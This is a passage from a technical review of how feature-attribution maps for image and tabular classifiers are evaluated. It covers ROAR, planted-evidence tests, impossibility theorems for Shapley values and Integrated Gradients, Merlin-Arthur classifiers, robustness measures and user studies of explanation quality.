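For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR got the order almost exactly backwards, ranking the noise above the map. Its preference for smooth maps can't be the cause, since noise makes a smooth map rougher. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the mask leaks information, which fits, because a compact hole in the shape of an object reveals more than scattered holes. Most of the improvement seems to come from removing less of the input. Fine-tuning made a clear difference in only one of the four columns, and even there the order wasn't perfect.

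When the tests kept the highest-scored pixels and removed others, all four ordered the image maps correctly. This version was much harder on sensor recordings from a boiler. A correct ordering scores +1, and plain removal scored 0.22, ROAR 0.36, R-Fidelity 0.53 and F-Fidelity 0.86. On film-review sentiment, plain removal already gave the right order, so the other tests could not improve on it.

Recognising noise is fairly easy, so a test that can do it may still be unable to distinguish between two good methods. The known order is also correct only if the original map was good. Fine-tuning changes the classifier too, although much less than training a new one for each method does.

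*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids both the unseen inputs and the leak. It trains the classifier on pictures with one patch deleted, chosen without regard to the content. The mask $M$ is then independent of the class, so $I(C;M) = H(M) - H(M \mid C) = 0$. The test is to delete each patch of a new picture in turn and measure how well the ranking of the resulting drops in the classifier's output agrees with the attribution map.

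This makes the test circular again. PMI for a class rises whenever the probability without the patch falls, so a method that calculated PMI with the same patches and fill would reproduce the ranking exactly and get a perfect score. The test measures how well other methods approximate the effect of deleting one patch, now on familiar inputs. That is sensible to measure, but redundant evidence still gets no credit.

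### Planted evidence

Another approach is to arrange the data so that the right answer is known. For *FunnyBirds* (2023), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth created artificial bird pictures from which they can remove individual parts, such as the beak. They redraw the bird by computer without the part, so no pixels are blanked out or filled in. Comparing the classifier's outputs with and without a part shows how much that part matters, and an attribution map should match this result. Whether a beakless bird is a familiar input still depends on the training pictures, but the experimenter controls those.

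Planting evidence in the data doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. Bhalla and colleagues planted noise in chest X-rays of one class, then moved it to the other class to check whether the model used it. Without such a check, an attribution map that doesn't highlight the planted evidence could still correctly show what the model relies on.

Information-theoretic methods have had mixed results on such tests. TimeX++ and REAL-X did well on their synthetic data, but the other selectors that Jethani and colleagues tested often missed the deciding feature.

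One can calculate the ideal information-theoretic score exactly for Hooker and colleagues' 16 features. With the vectors from the earlier example, the strongest feature adds 0.83 bits about $z$ once the other fifteen are known. The other three informative features add 0.03 bits each, and the twelve noise features add 0.01 each. The ranking is correct, but the features are so redundant that three of the four informative ones score only slightly above the noise and would look much like it on a coloured map.

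A planted cue can also receive almost no attribution if the rest of the picture predicts it. Suppose every gull photograph in the training set has a red dot in one corner, and the classifier gives "gull" a probability of 0.95 with the dot and 0.05 without it. If the dot is painted over with the colour of the sky, its PMI is $\log_2(0.95/0.05)$, or 4.2 bits. A generative model trained on the same photographs may have learned to put a dot there in pictures of gulls. If it paints the dot back in seven of eight samples, the average prediction is 0.84 and the PMI falls to 0.18 bits.

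As with the patch of blue sky, the low score correctly measures what the dot adds to the rest of the picture. But planted-evidence tests are usually meant to show which cue the classifier uses, so they are biased against conditional removal whenever the cue is predictable. PatchSampler might pass this test by accident, because it uses only the pixels near the hole, which may not include the gull.

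### Which rankings hold up

Blücher and colleagues' final comparison gives some idea of which results hold when the test changes. The first column of scores uses their symmetric measure with the simple inpainting fill. The second removes patches only in order from most to least influential and uses diffusion fills. Random maps score 0 in both, but the scales differ, so only the order within a column is meaningful.

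| Method | Both orders, inpainting | Most influential first, diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values with average colour | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| LRP | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| One patch at a time | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Saliency | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The broad order is the same. Shapley values, LRP and removing one patch at a time do better than the three simple gradient methods, and gradient times input is far behind. The order at the top is less certain, since LRP and this version of the Shapley values swap ranks. LRP needs only one backward pass through the network, so a user with little computing power loses little by choosing it.

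The row for one patch at a time is the most relevant because it compares log probabilities and so appears to use the same formula as PMI. Its fill was inpainting in the first column and training-set patches in the second. With inpainting, Shapley values based on the same log probabilities scored 0.47, compared with 0.33 for single patches. Most of that gap probably comes from redundant evidence, which gets credit only under Shapley values.

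How well Integrated Gradients scores depends heavily on the test. It does no better than random under ROAR but clearly better here. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) also used the deletion test. There, the first deletions chosen by Integrated Gradients lowered the output faster than those chosen by LRP or a covering method. The curve then levelled off, so Integrated Gradients would have ranked first only if the test had stopped early. The review connects this pattern with adversarial examples, so the first deletions may have lowered the output as an adversarial change would, without removing much evidence.

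Hooker and colleagues' ranking of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad above plain SmoothGrad doesn't hold generally either. When Rong and colleagues applied all three to Integrated Gradients and used their harder-to-detect fill, plain SmoothGrad came first and VarGrad last. The two studies also used different datasets and networks, so the fill may not be the only reason their results differ.

In Yi and colleagues' experiments, PMI kept its lead whether they filled the deleted pixels with grey or with CA-GAN. Both versions removed the highest-scored pixels first and used the original classifier, without training it on images with gaps. The experiments didn't vary the order of removal or control for the smoothness of the maps, and PMI maps are smooth because each pixel's score is an average over overlapping patches.

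## What can these attributions be trusted to show?

An attribution method can do well on all these tests and still mislead someone who reads too much into its scores. In the earlier gull example, the patch with the beak had a PMI of 1 bit. A reader could draw at least four conclusions from that number or the map around it, and each requires different evidence.

- The beak carries information about the classifier's answer. This requires replacements that occur with the right probabilities and, for information about the actual bird, an accurate classifier as well.
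- The classifier relied on the beak. This requires a nonzero score from removing one part at a time with realistic replacements. A conditional Shapley value isn't enough.
- A particular change to the beak would change the output. PMI can't show this because it depends on an average. Half of the eight replacements gave "gull" a probability of 0.7 and half gave 0.1, but eight replacements that all gave 0.4 would have led to the same score. To find out, one has to make the change and run the classifier.
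- The low-scored parts of the picture don't matter. To check this, one has to remove them all together, since redundant parts can each score zero. Even the zero-bit guarantee of Information Bottleneck Attribution shows only that the classifier can manage without a region.

Many uses of attribution depend on knowing how a change to the input would affect the model's output. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to do differently, and a hospital wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

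### Opposite behaviour, same score

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that many popular methods can't answer such questions reliably. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$, often the training data:

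$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\left[f(X)\right].$$

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around its current value and that some baseline inputs lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It also assumes that the model comes from a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last requirement.

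Suppose a lender's model uses only income. An applicant who earns £50,000 gets an output of 0.6, and the average over all applicants is 0.5, so completeness fixes the score of income at 0.1. In one version of the model, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.7 as income goes from £45,000 to £55,000. In another, it falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The two versions can differ at other incomes so that both still average 0.5. Income gets the same score for this applicant in both versions, although a raise would help the applicant in the first and hurt them in the second.

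The formal result concerns any rule that uses the score to decide whether the output rises or falls. Let the specificity be the rule's lowest probability of a correct answer over all rising models, and the sensitivity its lowest probability over all falling ones. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, so in the worst case no rule based on the score does better than guessing. The same limit applies to determining whether the output responds to the feature at all.

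Training may rarely produce such awkward models, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on trained networks, ten for each of eight datasets (five of tables and three of images). They measured how well the attributions predict whether the output rises with a feature, and whether it is unusually sensitive to that feature, for changes of up to a tenth of the feature's range. Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

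The results on tabular data are a problem for anyone who uses these scores to give advice. The image results are harder to apply to attribution maps, because the experiments changed one pixel at a time and most maps are meant to identify larger regions.

### Which information-theoretic methods does this affect?

The theorem covers marginal Shapley values of a log probability if the method averages the logarithms. It doesn't cover PMI, Information Bottleneck Attribution, FIDO or Learning to Explain, because they aren't complete, meaning that their scores for separate parts don't add up to a fixed total. Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional Shapley values to future work, though they expect similar results.

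These attributions fall outside the theorem, but they can still fail to distinguish models that behave differently. PMI depends only on the original prediction and the average prediction without the part. In the lending example, income has a PMI of $\log_2(0.6/0.5)$, or 0.26 bits, and an information gain of 0.03 bits under both versions of the model. Since income is the only feature, marginal and conditional removal are identical here, so even a perfect generative model wouldn't help distinguish the two versions.

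Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a more general negative result in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* by asking what an explanation rules out. Before receiving the explanation, the user knows the kind of model and its prediction for one input. The explanation is uninformative if, for almost any finite sample of other inputs, it rules out none of the sets of predictions that were possible before.

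By this definition, marginal Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. They depend only on the tree's average output and its output for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. When features vary continuously, a random sample almost never contains such an input. A deep enough tree can therefore give any predictions on the sample without changing the Shapley values. The same is true when any finite number of inputs are explained.

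The argument also seems to apply to PMI, which depends on even fewer inputs, namely those that match the explained input in all but one feature.

Marginal Shapley values become informative if the user knows that the tree's depth is limited, so Günther and colleagues recommend giving people information about the model's complexity along with the explanation. Their standard is strict: an explanation is informative only if it lets the user exclude some models with certainty. They leave to future research the possibility that an explanation could make some models much less likely than others without excluding them. They also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging. Their proofs cover tabular data, and they leave the question open for language models.

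### Running the model on the change itself

Bilodeau and colleagues' advice is to define the question exactly and then run the model on enough relevant inputs to answer it. Suppose the output can't change by more than $L$ per unit of a feature, and the user wants to detect any change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a range of length $\delta$. They show that $n$ randomly chosen values detect such a change with probability

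$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs. If the number kept growing at that rate, an 8-by-8 colour patch, which has 192 values, would need more than $10^{76}$. Nobody can check every possible change to a patch, but checking a specific change takes only one run. Yi and colleagues checked specific changes when they erased letters from the "BAND-AID" pictures.

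*Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) shows that attributions can still help when they are designed for a specific task. Its method starts from counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that produce the outcome the user wants, and uses Shapley values to choose which alterations to keep. Across four datasets and twelve models, keeping 26–45% of the alterations was enough for the same effect.

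### Merlin, Arthur and Morgana

Another approach is to build a classifier whose explanations come with a guarantee. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, adapt a game from the theory of interactive proofs. Arthur is a network that classifies a picture from a few selected pixels and can answer "Don't know". Merlin selects pixels that lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana selects pixels that lead Arthur to a wrong one. Arthur isn't told which of them selected the pixels.

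Morgana's job is to prevent hidden codes, such as the selector that showed the top left corner of the sky for a gull and the top right for a kite. If Arthur learned that code, Morgana could show him the top left corner of a kite picture and he would answer "gull". Arthur does better to answer "Don't know" when he sees only sky, so Merlin has to find pixels that themselves distinguish the classes.

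The guarantee concerns the precision of Merlin's selections. Take the pixels he selected in one picture and find every picture that contains the same pixels with the same values. The precision is the share of those pictures that belong to the same class. If the average precision is $\mathrm{Pr}$ and the two classes are equally common, the selected pixels carry on average at least

$$1 + \mathrm{Pr}\log_2 \mathrm{Pr} + (1-\mathrm{Pr})\log_2(1-\mathrm{Pr})$$

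bits about the class. Measuring precision directly is impossible for most photographs, because no two share the same pixels. Wäldchen and colleagues instead prove a lower bound:

$$\mathrm{Pr} \ge 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1 - \epsilon_c + \kappa\,\epsilon_s/(\alpha B)}.$$

The bound has five ingredients:

- $\epsilon_c$, the completeness error, is how often Arthur fails to give the right class when Merlin selects the pixels.
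- $\epsilon_s$, the soundness error, is how often Morgana gets him to give the wrong class.
- $B$ is the ratio of the more common class to the rarer one.
- $\alpha$ compares Morgana's success rate with Merlin's on pictures that contain the pixels Merlin uses.
- $\kappa$, the asymmetric feature correlation, measures whether features that are spread over many pictures in one class are concentrated in a few pictures of the other.

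Researchers can measure the two error rates and the class ratio on a test set without any model of the data distribution. An opponent who looks for misleading pixels replaces such a model. The difficulty is $\kappa$, which Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate with pictures of fish and fruit. One class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The other class has six pictures that each show a single fruit, and one picture of all six fish. Each fish appears once in each class, so seeing it gives no information about the class. Merlin can still use "any fish" as a code for the first class, and Morgana can exploit this in only one picture out of seven. In this example, $\kappa$ is 6.

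Suppose both error rates are 5%, the classes are balanced and $\alpha = 1$. If $\kappa = 1$, the precision is at least 0.90, which guarantees 0.53 bits about the class. If $\kappa = 6$, the precision is at least 0.71, which guarantees 0.13 bits. If $\kappa = 20$, the lower bound on precision is below 0.5, which guarantees no information.

Nobody knows how to confirm that $\kappa$ is small for a realistic dataset. In the worst case, it can grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ stay moderate, and suggest that Merlin would struggle to find the feature sets that make $\kappa$ large. For pairs of handwritten digits, they could estimate the precision directly, and it was always above the bound they calculated under this assumption. The bound was close for large selections and far too low for very small ones. These results are encouraging,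 but handwritten digits are an easy dataset.

The researchers also tried to make the system hide discrimination. They trained it on census data to accept only men and penalised Merlin for showing Arthur the person's sex. Without Morgana's influence, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur could infer the sex from which feature he was shown. When the researchers required high soundness, Merlin either revealed the sex or, under a larger penalty, could no longer communicate it, and accuracy fell to 45%.

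For this experiment, the researchers removed marital status and relationship, which are closely tied to sex. With those features included, Merlin could use them to indicate sex because they do carry that information, so the guarantee doesn't identify causes. Arthur does rely on the selected pixels, which are its only input, but the guarantee applies only to classifiers built this way, not to existing ones. It also doesn't cover the pixels that Merlin leaves out.

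### Robustness

People may also distrust a method if its map changes a lot when the picture barely changes. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual tests for this confuse instability in the method with instability in the classifier. Those tests often add a little noise and compare the maps, but if the noise changes the classifier's output, a good map should change too. In one of their examples, barely visible noise made the classifier mislabel about half of the altered pictures.

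The robustness test compares a picture only with variants that look similar and have a similar logit for the predicted class. A separate GAN, trained on about 1,500 copies of the picture, generates the variants. The robustness score is the average distance between their attribution maps. On three image datasets, this score ranked the attribution methods in the same order for well-trained and badly trained networks, while older measures gave different orders.

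The new score also has problems. The researchers allowed the logit to differ by up to 5, which can change the odds between two classes by a factor of about 150. A classifier can also produce equal outputs from different evidence. If one variant hides a gull's beak and another hides its feet, the classifier may be equally confident in both, but the maps should differ. A method that produced the same map for every picture would get a perfect robustness score, even though it would be useless.

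Kiourti and colleagues found signs of a conflict between robustness and faithfulness. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest faithfulness score, while Integrated Gradients did badly on robustness and well on faithfulness. They measured faithfulness by setting many pixels to a fixed value, so unseen inputs may have affected the faithfulness scores. None of the methods they tested was information-theoretic.

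*The Attribution Impossibility* gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be at once faithful, complete and stable across retrained models, because equally good models can rely on different features.

### Can people find faults with attribution maps?

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether 15 attribution methods could reveal faults planted in image classifiers. In one test, every bird in the training pictures appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The classifier learned to use the background as a shortcut. When shown backgrounds with no animal, it labelled 97% of them with the animal they had been paired with in training.

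The maps did highlight the background. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored 0.44 to 0.70 for similarity to an ideal map that gives all the credit to the background, while random maps score about zero. The other two, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, scored below 0.08, although they did best in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test. All 15 did well on a more lenient comparison, but it used each method's own map of the empty background as part of the standard.

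Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels to test whether attribution maps could reveal mislabelled data. A picture's map looked much the same whether the classifier had been trained on its correct or incorrect label, so the maps were little use for finding the errors. This is unsurprising, because a map shows where the classifier finds evidence, not whether the label is right. In some settings, a classifier's maps for inputs from a domain it wasn't trained on also looked like those of a classifier trained on that domain, so a user couldn't recognise the mismatch by eye.

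They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each one. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal classifier, 2 for one that relied on the background and 1 for one trained on wrong labels. Participants mostly rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels because of its predictions, not its maps. Many noticed that the maps for the classifier that relied on the background highlighted the wrong area, yet some still recommended it.

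A model's reliance on a background that fills most of the picture is also easy to show on an attribution map. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, report that conventional attributions missed shortcuts based on small patches. Their method found these shortcuts by linking a prediction to specific regions of specific training images.

These studies used real attribution methods, so poor results could come from the maps or from the people reading them. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, separated the two by making artificial maps of known quality. They showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, according to whether a short section contained an added peak or valley. The curves had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the map to find the right section. After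 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new curves, where guessing would be right about half the time.

| Overlap of the map with the right section | Average accuracy | Participants who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Maps with 70% overlap were hardly better than guessing. The difference between 85% and 100% overlap was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether an improvement of that size on a faithfulness benchmark would help users. Even with perfect maps, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers, and 11 of those 23 couldn't correctly describe the rule.

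The task was artificial, and a person who knows the subject might do better with a real model. But the participants' sense of understanding was a poor guide to their performance. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were close to chance.
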